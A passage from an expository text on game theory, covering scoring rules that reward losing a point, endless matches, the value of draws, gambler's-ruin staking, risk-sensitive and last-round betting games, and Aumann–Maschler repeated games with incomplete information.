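Under the last rule, a player who loses the first point serves for the rest of the match and wins both remaining points with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If A tries to win the first point, A's overall chance of winning the match is 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.416. A can raise this to 0.64 by serving into the net until the point is lost. The catch-up rule also gives the loser the serve, but it doesn't create the same incentive to lose the first point, because a player who then draws level has to hand the serve back.

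### Fighting to lose

In January 1994, Barbados played Grenada in a football qualifier for the Caribbean Cup and needed to win by two goals to advance. Under the organisers' rules, a drawn match went to extra time, where the first goal ended the match and counted double. Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. Barbados was still ahead, but a 2–1 win would have eliminated it. A few minutes later, its players deliberately scored an own goal to make it 2–2 and force extra time.

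If Barbados had a 10 per cent chance of scoring again in normal time and a 50 per cent chance of scoring first in extra time, the own goal raised its chance of qualifying from 10 to 50 per cent. Grenada could now qualify by scoring at either end, because it would go through whether it won or lost 3–2. Barbados therefore spent the last minutes defending both goals. It then scored in extra time, won 4–2 and qualified.

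The teams' interests were opposed throughout, because only one could advance, but the scoring rule had reversed what each wanted from the next goal. When the importance of a point is negative, the formula for the match payoff still holds, but A now wants π to be as small as possible and B wants it to be as large as possible, so both players are trying to lose the point. How they should play it depends on the sign of the importance, not its size.

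Lasso de la Vega and Volij base their version of the theory on this observation. They relabel the outcomes of each point so that player 1 wins it when play moves to the successor state from which player 1 has the better prospects. If the two successors of every state have different values, then in every equilibrium where the players' mixtures depend only on the current state, both players play minimax in the relabelled point games. This condition is weaker than match monotonicity because it allows a scoring rule to reward losing a point, provided that the players recognise when it does.

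The change of sign can still mislead someone who has simplified the point game. It does not change the optimal mixtures in the two-by-two serving game, because mixtures that equalise the payoffs still do so when every preference is reversed. But that game omits serving into the net, which nobody would choose while points are worth winning. When points are worth losing, serving into the net is the server's best action, and the receiver cannot prevent it.

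### Matches that might never end

A tennis game has no maximum length, because at deuce, when the players are level and one must go two points ahead to win, they can keep returning to the same score. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 1975 game between Anthony Fawcett and Keith Glass in which the score went back to deuce 37 times. Backward induction cannot start from the last point of such a game, but an equation gives the server's chance of winning from deuce, D. If the server has a 0.65 chance of winning each point, the server wins the next two with probability 0.4225, and the players split them and return to deuce with probability 0.455. Then D = 0.4225 + 0.455 × D, so D is about 0.775. With this value, one can solve the rest of the game backwards from deuce.

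The theory must also assign a payoff to a match that never ends. Lasso de la Vega and Volij report that Walker and colleagues treat it as the worst outcome for both players. A player who is likely to lose then has no reason to stall, but the match is no longer strictly zero-sum, because both players would rather finish it. Lasso de la Vega and Volij instead give each player 0 for an endless match, compared with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Anderson and colleagues give each player half a win. The choice of payoff makes no practical difference in tennis, because the chance of returning to deuce forever is zero. In the example, the chance of returning to deuce ten times in a row is about 1 in 2,600.

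When a player can prolong a match at will, a tiny change at one point can reverse which point that player should choose next. In an example from Lasso de la Vega and Volij, player 1 chooses between two points. At the deciding point, player 1 wins the match with probability p, say 0.9, and otherwise loses it. At the side point, player 1 either wins the match or returns to the same choice, and player 2 can hold the chance of winning there down to a small number δ. If δ is zero, player 2 can send player 1 back forever, so player 1 should go to the deciding point. If δ is one in a thousand, player 1 should choose the side point every time, because it carries no risk of losing and will eventually produce a win. Lasso de la Vega and Volij show that changes elsewhere in a match can affect the minimax play at a point only by reversing which of the possible next points a player should prefer.

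Hugh Everett showed in 1957 that some endless contests have no equilibrium. In one version of his example, an intruder is hiding in a building that the guard can search only once. Each night, the intruder hides or runs, and the guard searches or waits. He is caught if he runs while she searches, and he escapes if he runs while she waits or if she searches while he hides. If he hides and she waits, they play again the next night. If he runs with probability 0.01 each night, he escapes with probability at least 0.99, and a smaller probability of running guarantees him a higher probability of escape. But he cannot guarantee escape. If he never runs, she can wait forever, and if he might run on some night, she can search on that night. A night here has three possible results (escape, capture or another night), so the example falls outside Walker and colleagues' definition of a match.

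### What a score leaves out

The theorem assumes that a point affects the future only through who wins it. Anderson and colleagues doubt this for tennis, because a server may be more accurate when repeating a recent serve, and a receiver may be better prepared for one. They call these effects muscle memory and add the directions of the last two first serves to the state. The next state then depends on where the serve went as well as on who won the point, so there can be more than two possible next states. Two serves with the same chance of winning the point may no longer be equally good.

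This makes the optimal mix depend on the score. Suppose, in the best-of-three example, that serving left warms up A's arm and adds 0.03 to A's chance of winning the next point. If A served right on the first point, A should serve left on the second with probability 0.56 when leading 1–0 and 0.52 when trailing 0–1, instead of 0.53 in both cases. The score matters because A benefits from the warm-up only if there is a third point, which requires A to lose the second point when leading and win it when trailing.

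Fatigue creates a stronger link between points. *Rules create unequal rewards* treats tennis as a problem of allocating limited resources, where a player has reason to save energy on less important points. In the model of Walker and colleagues, a player can always make the full effort and so has no reason to save energy.

The theorem also assumes that both players know the table of winning chances. Walker and Wooders chose matches between well-known professionals partly because each would have a good idea of what the other could do. Players who have never met may use the early points to find out which serves work, and a player who expects this may want to hide a weakness or a strength. Those points then affect the opponent's beliefs as well as the score.

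## Games with more than two outcomes per round

Suppose a chess player can play a game daringly or cautiously. If she plays daringly, she wins with probability 0.45 and otherwise loses. If she plays cautiously, she draws with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses. If a win has a utility of 1, a loss 0 and a draw d, daring play has an expected utility of 0.45 and cautious play 0.9 × d, so caution is better only if d is above 0.5.

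With two outcomes, everyone who prefers to win ranks gambles by the chance of winning. This is why Wooders and Shachat's theorem does not depend on risk attitudes and why experimenters sometimes pay subjects in lottery tickets for a single prize. With three outcomes, two people who both prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss can still choose differently if they value a draw differently. The same person can choose differently at different scores if the score affects that value.

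### Draws that lead to a replay

A third outcome causes no problems if it only makes the players repeat the round. *The value of a draw* (Lasso de la Vega and Volij, 2020) proves this for matches in which the players replay a drawn point. In an example from the paper's 2016 version, each side in a simplified game of chess has two plans. The table gives White's chances.

| | Black's plan 1 | Black's plan 2 |
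|---|---|---|
| White's plan 1 | win 2/3, draw 1/3 | win 8/27, draw 1/3, lose 10/27 |
| White's plan 2 | draw 1/2, lose 1/2 | win 2/3, draw 1/3 |

To solve this game, we need to know what a draw is worth. If the players replay the game until someone wins, a draw is worth White's chance of winning from a fresh start. But that chance depends on how they play, which depends on what a draw is worth. We therefore need a number e such that, when a draw counts as a fraction e of a win, the value of the game is also e.

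The value of the game would be 0.43 if a draw counted for nothing and 0.79 if it counted as a full win. The value assigned to a draw equals the value of the game when both are 2/3. The top row of the table then becomes 0.89 and 0.52, and the bottom row 0.33 and 0.89. White chooses plan 1 with probability 0.6, Black chooses plan 1 with probability 0.4, and White eventually wins with probability 2/3.

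No pair of plans leads to a draw more than half the time, so raising the worth of a draw by 0.1 raises the value of the game by at most 0.05. Because the value rises more slowly than the worth of a draw, the two can be equal at only one number. The same argument works whenever every pair of actions has some chance of ending the point.

Lasso de la Vega and Volij put this game into a match that a player wins by going two points ahead. Player A has the white pieces when the score is level and the black pieces when either player leads. With black, A wins each point with probability 1/3, so a draw is worth 1/3 of a point to A. The next table relates this value to A's chances of winning the match.

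| Score for A | A's chance now | After a win | After a loss | Worth of a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One behind | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Level | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| One ahead | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A draw leaves A's chance unchanged. For example, A's chance is 1/6 when one behind, which is a third of the way from 0 to 1/2, and 2/3 when one ahead, which is a third of the way from 1/2 to 1. A draw is therefore worth the same share of the stakes in both cases, so A should use the same mixture whether leading or trailing. The players can work out how to play each point without solving the rest of the match, as long as they know which result of the point each should want.

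The theorem requires the point to lead to only two new states. If a draw leads to a third state, the match may not have an equilibrium. This restriction matters in chess, where the players usually swap colours after a draw and so do not replay the same game. In the 1984 match between Karpov and Kasparov, a player needed six wins to take the match, and draws did not count. The organisers stopped it after five months and 48 games, with the score at 5–3.

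### Draws that change the score

Most chess matches award half a point for a draw. Cut the Knot's *Right Strategy for a Weaker Player* considers a two-game match of this kind, in which the weaker player can use the daring and cautious styles described above. If the match is level after two games, the next decisive game settles it. Cautious play can never win a game, so she should play daringly in the tie-break, which gives her a 0.45 chance of winning it.

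The other entries follow by working backwards.

| Situation | Her chance after a win | After a draw | After a loss | Worth of a draw | Better style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 2, one ahead | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | cautious |
| Game 2, level | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | daring |
| Game 2, one behind | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | daring |
| Game 1 | 0.945 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.33 | daring |

As before, a draw is valued by where it falls on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its value is above 0.5 only when the player is ahead, so she should play cautiously only then. Her chance of winning the match is 0.45 × 0.945 + 0.55 × 0.2025, or about 54 per cent. If she always played daringly, it would be about 43 per cent. She is the favourite in the match even though she never has more than a 45 per cent chance of winning a game. Bertsekas (2017) uses a match of this kind in *Approximate Dynamic Programming*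 to illustrate planning over several stages.

Her opponent makes no decisions in this example, but a real opponent would try to stop her from drawing when she is ahead. We can include the opponent's choices by treating the simplified chess game above as the last game of a match. If White needs a win, a draw is worth nothing, and White should choose plan 1 with probability 0.64. If a draw is enough, it is worth as much as a win, and the probability falls to 0.57. Black should choose plan 1 with probability 0.36 in the first case and 0.43 in the second.

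Winning a round is better than losing it at both scores. If the game had only two outcomes, that would be enough for Walker, Wooders and Amir's theorem to apply. With draws, the players also need to know how a draw would affect their chances of winning the match.

### Playing until someone is broke

When players compete for money, a round can have as many outcomes as there are possible payments. *Repeated zero-sum games with budget* (Sørensen, 2012) studies two players who repeat a zero-sum game until one has all the coins, each trying to maximise their chance of being that player. If exactly one coin changes hands every round, there are only two outcomes, and winning a round always improves a player's position. Playing minimax in each round is then optimal, however many coins each player has.

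Now suppose one player, A, can double the stakes before each round. A has 4 of the 10 coins and wins each round with probability 0.45. Someone who considered each round separately would never double, because this raises the expected loss from 0.1 coins to 0.2. To find A's chance of winning everything, let α be the chance of losing a round divided by the chance of winning it, here 0.55/0.45 or about 1.22. A player with c of the C coins who plays for one coin a round wins them all with probability

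(α^c − 1) / (α^C − 1).

With c = 4 and C = 10, A's chance is about 19 per cent. Playing every round at double stakes is the same as playing for single coins with half as many coins, so c = 2 and C = 5, and A's chance rises to about 29 per cent.

A loses a tenth of a coin on average for every coin staked. Before the contest ends, A stakes an average of about 21 coins at single stakes but only about 11 at double stakes. The larger stakes end the contest sooner, so the disadvantage has less time to accumulate. If A won each round with probability 0.55, doubling would instead reduce A's chance of winning everything from 64 to 52 per cent.

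If A could stake any number of coins, A should begin by staking all 4 and, after a win, stake 2 of the 8. Pontiggia (2005), in *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities*, recalls Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's result that a gambler who must reach a target by making unfavourable bets should play boldly, staking everything or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less. Bold play gives A a chance of about 33 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in a fair game. With favourable bets, the gambler should play timidly, staking one coin at a time.

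Dubins and Savage's gambler plays against fixed odds. Pontiggia also lets the opponent choose a stake. In one of her games, A stakes a coins and B stakes b, and A wins B's stake with probability w × a/(a + b). Otherwise, B wins A's stake. If w = 1, the game is fair and any stakes are in equilibrium. If w is below 1, in the unique equilibrium A stakes everything and B stakes one coin each round.

Suppose w = 0.9 and A again has 4 of the 10 coins. If both always staked one coin, A would win each round with probability 0.45 and all ten coins with probability 0.19, as before. In equilibrium, A needs six wins in a row and succeeds with probability 0.9⁶ × 0.4, or about 0.21. The 0.4 is A's chance in a fair game, and each of the six rounds multiplies it by the handicap of 0.9. B stakes as little as possible to make A face the handicap more often.

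### A minimax strategy that never wins

In the doubling example, A gives up about ten percentage points by playing for the best result in each round. Sørensen constructs a game in which A gives up almost everything by doing so. In one version, B chooses a number from 1 to 100, and A chooses between two kinds of action. With a safe action, A names one number and loses a coin if B has chosen it. Otherwise, no coins change hands. With a risky action, A covers a set of 49 numbers, winning a coin if B's number is in the set and losing one if it isn't.

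If A names a number at random, A loses an average of 0.01 coins a round. If A chooses at random among a hundred sets that together cover every number equally often, A wins with probability 0.49 and loses with probability 0.51, for an average loss of 0.02 coins. Naming a random number is therefore A's only minimax strategy for the stage game. But this strategy can never win a coin, so A is certain to go broke eventually, even when starting with 99 coins against 1. From the same start, A would win all 100 coins with probability 0.96 by choosing a random set each round. With enough numbers and coins, the probability that A wins by choosing random sets can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

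The minimax strategy fails because it overvalues a draw by 0.01. A player who maximises expected coins treats a round with no payment as halfway between winning a coin and losing one, so a draw counts as 0.5 of a win. But after a draw A must play again, with a 0.49 chance of winning the next coin, so the correct value is 0.49. If a draw is valued at 0.5, the safe actions are worth 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, slightly more than the 0.49 of the risky ones. At the correct value, the safe actions are worth only 0.485. The error therefore leads A to keep choosing the safe actions, which makes defeat certain, when the risky ones would give it a 0.49 chance of winning.

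For games with larger payments, one could solve a separate game for each division of the coins, but this may require too much computation, and a player may not know how many coins the opponent has. Sørensen instead looks for one strategy that a player can use throughout. He replaces a payment of k coins by the utility

(α^k − 1) / ln α

and searches for the α at which the transformed game has a value of zero. The player then uses a minimax strategy of the transformed game in every round. The curve is convex for a player at a disadvantage, who becomes risk-loving, and concave for one with an advantage. In the number game, α is 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, and the method selects the risky actions. In the doubling game, α is about 1.11, and it selects double stakes.

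Sørensen also bounds how far his strategy can fall short of the best one. For A in the doubling game, it guarantees a chance of at least 24 per cent, and no strategy can guarantee more than about 32 per cent. If no more than one coin ever changes hands, the two bounds are equal, so the strategy is optimal.

Sørensen tested the method on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting, in which the first player loses 1/18 of a coin per hand on average. The first player should normally bluff with the lowest card one time in three. When the players continue until one is broke, his method raises this to 37.6 per cent. The second player, who has the advantage, bluffs less often, 29.5 per cent of the time instead of 33.3. To compare the methods, he calculated the first player's chance of winning everything against the second player's fixed strategy, and the chance that the first player's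 own fixed strategy guarantees. As the players start with more coins, the gap between these two chances grows to about 20 percentage points with ordinary minimax strategies but falls below 3 with his.

The loss may be much smaller in other games. In earlier work on a full-scale poker tournament, Miltersen and Sørensen found that maximising chips in each hand was only slightly worse than maximising the chance of winning the tournament. Sørensen also describes a 2007 contest in which two professionals played four sessions against poker programs and lost only to Mr. Orange, which valued its winnings at 7 per cent above their real size. But a single session is little evidence, and the aim was to have the most money after a fixed number of hands, not to bankrupt the opponent.

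Sørensen estimates α at 1.03 to justify a similar adjustment for this form of poker. His formula divides by the standard deviation of a hand's result instead of the variance, as is usual. Dividing by the variance would make α only about 1.004. Luck affects each hand so much that a player should depart very little from ordinary minimax play.

### Risk attitudes and the score

When a round has more than two possible outcomes, a player's best mixture may depend on their risk attitude and on the score so far. It can depend on risk attitude without depending on the score.

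Bäuerle and Rieder (2016), in *Zero-Sum Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Games*, study players who evaluate an uncertain total X by

(1/γ) × ln E[e^(γX)],

where E is the average over all possible results. For small γ, this is roughly the mean of X plus γ/2 times its variance. Player A wants to make it as large as possible and player B as small as possible. A is risk-loving if γ is positive and risk-averse if γ is negative. Because both players evaluate the total by the same formula, their interests remain opposed over the whole sequence. They cannot both prefer a safe compromise, as the guard and the intruder could when both disliked risk.

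In Bäuerle and Rieder's example, A receives the following number of points.

| | B: left | B: right |
|---|---|---|
| A: top | 5 | 3 |
| A: bottom | 2 | 4 |

Their solution for A simplifies to playing bottom with probability e^γ/(1 + e^γ). This is 0.27 when γ is −1, 0.5 when A is risk-neutral and 0.73 when γ is 1. Even in a single round, the more A dislikes risk, the more often A plays top, where the worst result is 3 points, compared with 2 for bottom. B plays right with probability 0.75 in the risk-neutral game and about 0.80 when γ is −1 or 1.

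Suppose the players repeat this game and A already has S points. Adding S to the total multiplies e^(γX) by e^(γS), whatever happens in the current round. This changes the scale of the payoffs but not the optimal mixtures. Points from later rounds have the same effect if the players use fixed mixtures in those rounds. With γ = −1, A should therefore play bottom with probability 0.27 in every round, whatever its current score.

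If later points count for less, the mixture changes with time but still does not depend on the score. For example, if each round counts half as much as the one before and γ starts at 1, A should treat γ as 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. The probability of playing bottom falls from 0.73 to 0.62 and then 0.56, because the stakes shrink and A becomes nearly risk-neutral.

Other utility curves generally make the score matter too. Suppose A's utility is the square root of the total and B tries to minimise it. In the last round, A should play bottom with probability 0.46 if A has no points, but with probability almost 0.5 if A has 96. Over a range of a few points, the square root is closer to a straight line near a hundred than near zero, so a player with many points behaves almost as if risk-neutral. Bäuerle and Rieder note that optimal play generally depends on the history, but that the exponential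 criterion is an exception. This is why Sørensen can recommend one strategy for every division of the coins. His strategy is only approximate for larger payments because a player who is close to winning can't collect more coins than the opponent has left.

### Betting in the last round

The score matters even more when the prize goes to whoever finishes with the most money. In *Last Round Betting*, Ferguson and Melolidakis analyse the last round of such contests, which include the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and some casino tournaments. Two players with different amounts of money secretly choose how much to bet, and each then wins or loses that amount.

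Suppose the leader has 100 dollars, the trailing player has 70, and each independently wins their bet with probability 1/2. The trailing player needs to consider only two bets, nothing or everything. The leader can also choose between two bets, nothing or a moderate amount such as 50. The table gives the trailing player's chance of winning the prize.

| | Leader bets 0 | Leader bets 50 |
|---|---|---|
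| Trailing player bets 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Trailing player bets 70 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If the leader bets nothing, the trailing player has to bet and win. If the leader bets 50, the trailing player can bet nothing and take the prize if the leader loses. Betting 70 would require the trailing player to win as well as the leader to lose, because a losing leader still has 50 dollars. Each player should bet nothing with probability 1/3 and make the larger bet, 50 for the leader and 70 for the trailing player, with probability 2/3. The trailing player then takes the prize with probability 1/3.

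A player who is behind should not always take the largest risk. The leader sometimes bets enough to stay ahead even if the trailing player bets everything and wins, which gives the trailing player a reason to bet nothing. The leader benefits if the two bets tend to win or lose together, as when both contestants answer the same question. For example, if both bets win with probability 0.4, both lose with probability 0.4, and each is the only winner with probability 0.1, the trailing player's chance of winning the game falls from 0.33 to 0.28.

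With independent fair bets, the trailing player's chance rises in steps.

| Trailing player's money (leader has 100) | Chance of taking the prize |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 0 |
| 50 to just below 66.67 | 0.25 |
| 66.67 to just below 75 | 0.33 |
| 75 to just below 80 | 0.375 |

In the final round, a player with less than half the leader's money cannot win, because the leader can bet nothing and stay ahead. If the leader has 100 dollars, the trailing player might have good reason in the round before to take a risk to get from 49 dollars to 50, but none to get from 52 to 60. The value of an extra dollar thus depends on how much each player has, which a player who maximised expected money in every round would ignore.

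Ferguson and Melolidakis also find a few cases where the game has no value. At exactly $75 against $100, for example, this happens if the probability that both players win is positive but lower than the probability that only the trailing player wins. The players can bet any fraction of a dollar, so von Neumann's theorem for finite games does not apply, and a tiny change in a bet can turn a tie into a win.

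### When risk aversion pays

A player's attitude to risk determines how the player should play, and it can also affect what the player earns by changing how the opponent plays. In *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games*, Engelmann and Steiner (2006) ask when a risk-averse player earns more money on average than a risk-neutral one. Risk aversion makes a player give up some money for safety. But in a mixed equilibrium, the opponent has to keep the player indifferent between two actions. If the player comes to dislike the riskier action, the opponent must make it more attractive, which may raise the player's average earnings.

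Suppose the intruder can steal different amounts at the two doors. The table shows how many coins he takes.

| | Guard watches back | Guard watches front |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder tries front | 9 | 0 |
| Intruder tries back | 1 | 4 |

Suppose also that the guard counts a theft of 4 or 9 coins as a failure and does not care about a single coin. The intruder must then choose each door with probability 1/2 to keep her indifferent between watching the front and the back. If he is risk-neutral, she watches the back with probability 1/3, so that each door gives him 3 coins on average.

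If his utility is instead the square root of the coins he takes, the front door at these odds is worth 3 × 1/3 = 1 to him, and the back door is worth 1 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3, or about 1.67. She has to watch the back half the time to make him willing to try the front. He still chooses each door equally often, but the front now yields 4.5 coins on average and the back 2.5, so his average rises from 3 coins to 3.5.

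Engelmann and Steiner show that this effect depends on how much the opponent's choice matters to each player. Here, the guard's choice changes the intruder's haul by 9 coins if he tries the front and by 3 if he tries the back, a ratio of three to one. The guard's ratio is one to one. Risk aversion helps the intruder because his ratio is larger than the guard's, and it would reduce his average earnings if hers were larger. Risk aversion always helps a player who would prefer the same choice from the opponent whichever action the player takes.

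When two players with two actions each use the mixed equilibrium, and all eight payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, a small amount of risk aversion raises a player's average earnings in more than three out of four games. But independent payoffs rarely give the players directly opposed interests. If the guard in the example is risk-neutral and cares about every coin, the game is zero-sum in coins and the two ratios are equal. The intruder then has to try the front only one night in four, which earns him 3 coins on average whichever door she watches. His risk aversion therefore doesn't change his average earnings, though it still makes her watch the back more often.

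## Adversaries with private information

The results so far assume that both players know the stage game. Suppose instead that the intruder comes to photograph documents, and that only one of two rooms, at the front or the back of the building, has useful ones. He knows which room it is, while the guard thinks the two are equally likely. He gets a useful photograph if he enters the right room while she watches the other. In the morning she knows which room he tried, but not whether its documents were useful.

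If he goes straight to the right room, he succeeds on the first night with probability 1/2 against a guard who tosses a coin. But his choice reveals the room, so she watches it from then on and he gets nothing more. If he ignores what he knows and tosses a coin every night, she learns nothing, and he succeeds with probability 1/4 each night. Over a hundred nights, he can expect 25 useful photographs by tossing a coin and only half a photograph by going straight to the right room.

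Each night still has two outcomes, and the informed player always prefers to succeed. But his private information alone makes it a mistake to play each night as if it were the only one, because using the information can reveal it to his opponent. The Allies faced the same choice when deciding whether to act on decrypted Enigma messages.

### The model of Aumann and Maschler

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of such games in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. The reports were hard to obtain until they appeared as a book in 1995, but Sorin writes in *Reviews and Comments* that other theorists had long been building on them.

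*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) describes the standard model. Nature picks one of several zero-sum games, called states, with probabilities that both players know. Only player 1 learns which state it is. The two then play that game repeatedly. After each round both see the actions, but player 2 does not see the payoffs, since they might reveal the state without her having to infer it from player 1's behaviour. Renault's example is a market in which traders bargain over an asset and discover its value only at the end.

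The photograph game has the same payoffs as one of Renault's examples. The table gives the intruder's payoff in each state.

| | Documents in front, guard watches back | Documents in front, guard watches front | Documents in back, guard watches back | Documents in back, guard watches front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder enters front | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder enters back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the documents are in the front room. If the intruder ignores what he knows, the players are in effect repeating a single game whose payoffs are the averages of those in the two states. He gets p on average if he enters the front while she watches the back, 1 − p if he enters the back while she watches the front, and 0 otherwise. He should enter the front with probability 1 − p, which makes his expected payoff the same whichever room she watches. The value of this game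 is u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.16 if p is 0.8.

He can also reveal part of what he knows and ignore the rest. Suppose his first action moves the guard's belief from p to either p₁ or p₂, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ, and he ignores the state from then on. In the long run he gets an average of

λ × u(p₁) + (1 − λ) × u(p₂).

On a graph of u, this is the height at p of the straight line joining the points at p₁ and p₂. The greatest height he can reach this way, using any number of points, is the value at p of the concave hull of u, written cav u. The concave hull is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u, and it has the shape of a string pulled tight over the graph.

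Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run average value of the repeated game is cav u(p). In the photograph game, the graph of u is dome-shaped, so any line joining two of its points lies below it. The intruder should therefore reveal nothing, and the value is 0.25.

### When to reveal everything

In other games, secrecy has no value. Suppose two cameras cover the doors, but only one records, and only the intruder knows which. The guard can keep one camera's recording each night, and the police will examine the recordings at the end of the year. The intruder loses a point for every night they find him on a recording.

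If he ignored what he knew and chose a door at random, he would lose a quarter of a point a night at even odds. He loses nothing if he always uses the door with the broken camera. The guard soon works out which camera is broken, but this doesn't help her, because the working one shows an empty doorway. In this game, u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is convex and equals zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so cav u is zero everywhere.

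### When to reveal a part

Renault's third example is less obvious. Player 1 chooses between two rows and player 2 between three columns.

| | State a: left | State a: middle | State a: right | State b: left | State b: middle | State b: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If player 2 knows the state, she can hold player 1 to zero by choosing middle in state a or left in state b. If she thinks both states are equally likely and he ignores the state, she can hold him to zero on average by choosing right. So at even odds, player 1 gets zero whether he reveals everything or nothing.

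Suppose instead that she believes the state is a with probability 3/4, and that he always plays top. She now loses 3 on average if she plays left, and 1 if she plays middle or right. Right is a poor hedge because she is fairly sure of the state, but middle is still risky because she could be wrong. Her smallest average loss is also 1 at a belief of 1/4 if he always plays bottom. The graph of u thus has peaks of height 1 at 1/4 and 3/4, and falls to zero at 0, 1/2 and 1. The string runs straight between the peaks, so cav u is 1 at 1/2.

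To bring her belief to one of the peaks, player 1 makes a random choice that depends on the state. In state a he picks top with probability 3/4 and bottom with probability 1/4, and in state b he reverses these odds. He then plays the chosen row in every round. If she sees top, the probability that the state is a becomes

(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4.

Even if she knows exactly how he made the choice, she still loses at least 1 a round. Her belief is correct, because the state is *a* in three out of four cases where she sees *top*.

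Aumann and Maschler's splitting lemma extends this to any beliefs whose average is the original one. To produce belief pₛ with overall probability λₛ, player 1 sends signal s with probability λₛ × pₛ / p in state a and λₛ × (1 − pₛ) / (1 − p) in state b. For example, if player 2's belief starts at 0.6, player 1 can move it to 3/4 with probability 0.7 and to 1/4 with probability 0.3 by picking top with probability 0.875 in state a and about 0.44 in state b. He cannot raise her belief on average, because a Bayesian's current belief is the average of her possible future beliefs.

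### How fast the advantage shrinks

Let vₙ(p) be the value per round when the players know that the game will last n rounds. Renault gives the bounds

cav u(p) ≤ vₙ(p) ≤ cav u(p) + M × S / √n,

where M is the largest payoff in absolute terms and S is the sum of √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) over the states k. In the photograph game at even odds, M and S are both 1, so the error is at most 0.1 for 100 nights and 0.01 for 10,000.

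If the last night is known, the intruder can benefit by saving his information for it. If he picks a room by coin toss on the first 99 nights and goes to the right room on the hundredth, when the guard can no longer respond, he expects 99 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 25.25 useful photographs. By the upper bound, no plan can guarantee him more than 35. Saving the information for the last night is optimal in games of one, two and three nights, where the values per night are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.333. Renault shows that in every game of this kind, the value per round never rises as the number of rounds grows.

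The upper bound follows from a limit on how much the guard's belief can change. By the minimax theorem, we can assume that she knows the intruder's plan. She updates her belief each morning and plays her best strategy for the average game at that belief. He can get more than u on a given night only if his action depends on the state, and the more it does, the more her belief changes. The expected change in her belief is zero each night, so the expected squares of the changes add up to at most p(1 − p), here 0.25, however long the game lasts. The total size of the changes is largest when they are the same size every night. Over 100 nights, each change is then 0.05, for a total of 5. Her belief about the back room changes by the same amount, bringing the total to 10, so he can gain at most 10 extra photographs.

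The average gain disappears in long games, but the total can keep growing. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) considers games in which u is zero at every belief, so the error term is the informed player's whole profit. For a long time, the total grew in proportion to √n in every known game of this kind.

### The defender's side

A real guard wouldn't know the intruder's plan. If she tosses a coin every night, he can go to the right room every night and succeed half the time, which is twice the value. Any other rule that ignores the record does no better on average. If she watches the front with probability q, he succeeds with probability 1 − q when the documents are in the front and q when they are in the back, which averages 1/2 when the two rooms are equally likely. Stage-wise minimax play therefore fails for the defender as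 well as for the adversary. To hold him to the value, she has to react to what he has done.

David Blackwell's work on games with several payoffs at once (1956) provides a way to do so. The guard keeps two accounts. One records the share of nights on which the intruder entered the front while she watched the back, which is his average if the documents are in the front. The other does the same with the rooms swapped. She does not know which room holds the documents, so she tries to keep both accounts at or below 1/4. Each night, she watches the two rooms with probabilities proportional to the amounts by which their accounts exceed 1/4. For example, if the accounts are 0.35 for the front and 0.30 for the back, the excesses are 0.10 and 0.05, and she watches the front with probability 2/3. If only one account is above 1/4, she watches that room, and if neither is, she can watch either room.

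If an intruder always enters at the front, the guard is soon there three nights in four. Whatever he does, both accounts end up close to 1/4 or below it, and by Renault's bound his expected average over 10,000 nights is at most 0.27. The rule doesn't require her to know his plan, so he cannot bluff her. Sorin describes another method, which also works when the guard does not see the intruder's moves clearly. The guard plays an optimal strategy for the one-night game, then for the two-night game, then for the three-night game and so on, forgetting everything at the start of each block.

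These strategies cap what the adversary can gain by planning ahead. In the photograph game, the cap equals what an intruder would get if he did not know the right room either, so in the long run he profits from the guard's ignorance and his own knowledge adds nothing. In the game with three columns, his knowledge is worth 1 a round, because the game would have a value of zero if both players were equally ignorant.

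### When both sides have secrets

The guard, player 2, may also have a secret, such as which of her alarms works. Each player then wants the other to reveal information first. Sorin explains that player 2 can play without using her own information until player 1 has revealed nearly everything his plan will ever reveal, and then respond. Player 1 can do the same.

When both players have private information, the order of commitment can matter. Renault gives an example by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in which each player has one of two equally likely secrets. In the infinitely repeated game, player 1 can guarantee an average payoff of only −1/4, but player 2 cannot hold him below 0, so the game has no value. Every finite version does have a value, by von Neumann's theorem, and Mertens and Zamir proved that these values converge as the number of rounds grows. But no single pair of strategies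 works well in all long versions of the game, so the players need to know roughly how long it will last.

### Other aims, other opponents

Aumann and Maschler's players care about their average payoff. In *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) allow any payoff that depends only on the long run, so changing a finite number of rounds makes no difference. A player might also care about how much the payoff fluctuates from round to round, or want successes to exceed a certain frequency. They prove that the most the informed player can guarantee is still cav u. He needs to reveal information only once, at the start. Delaying does not help him, because the opponent can wait until the revealing is over and play well from then on.

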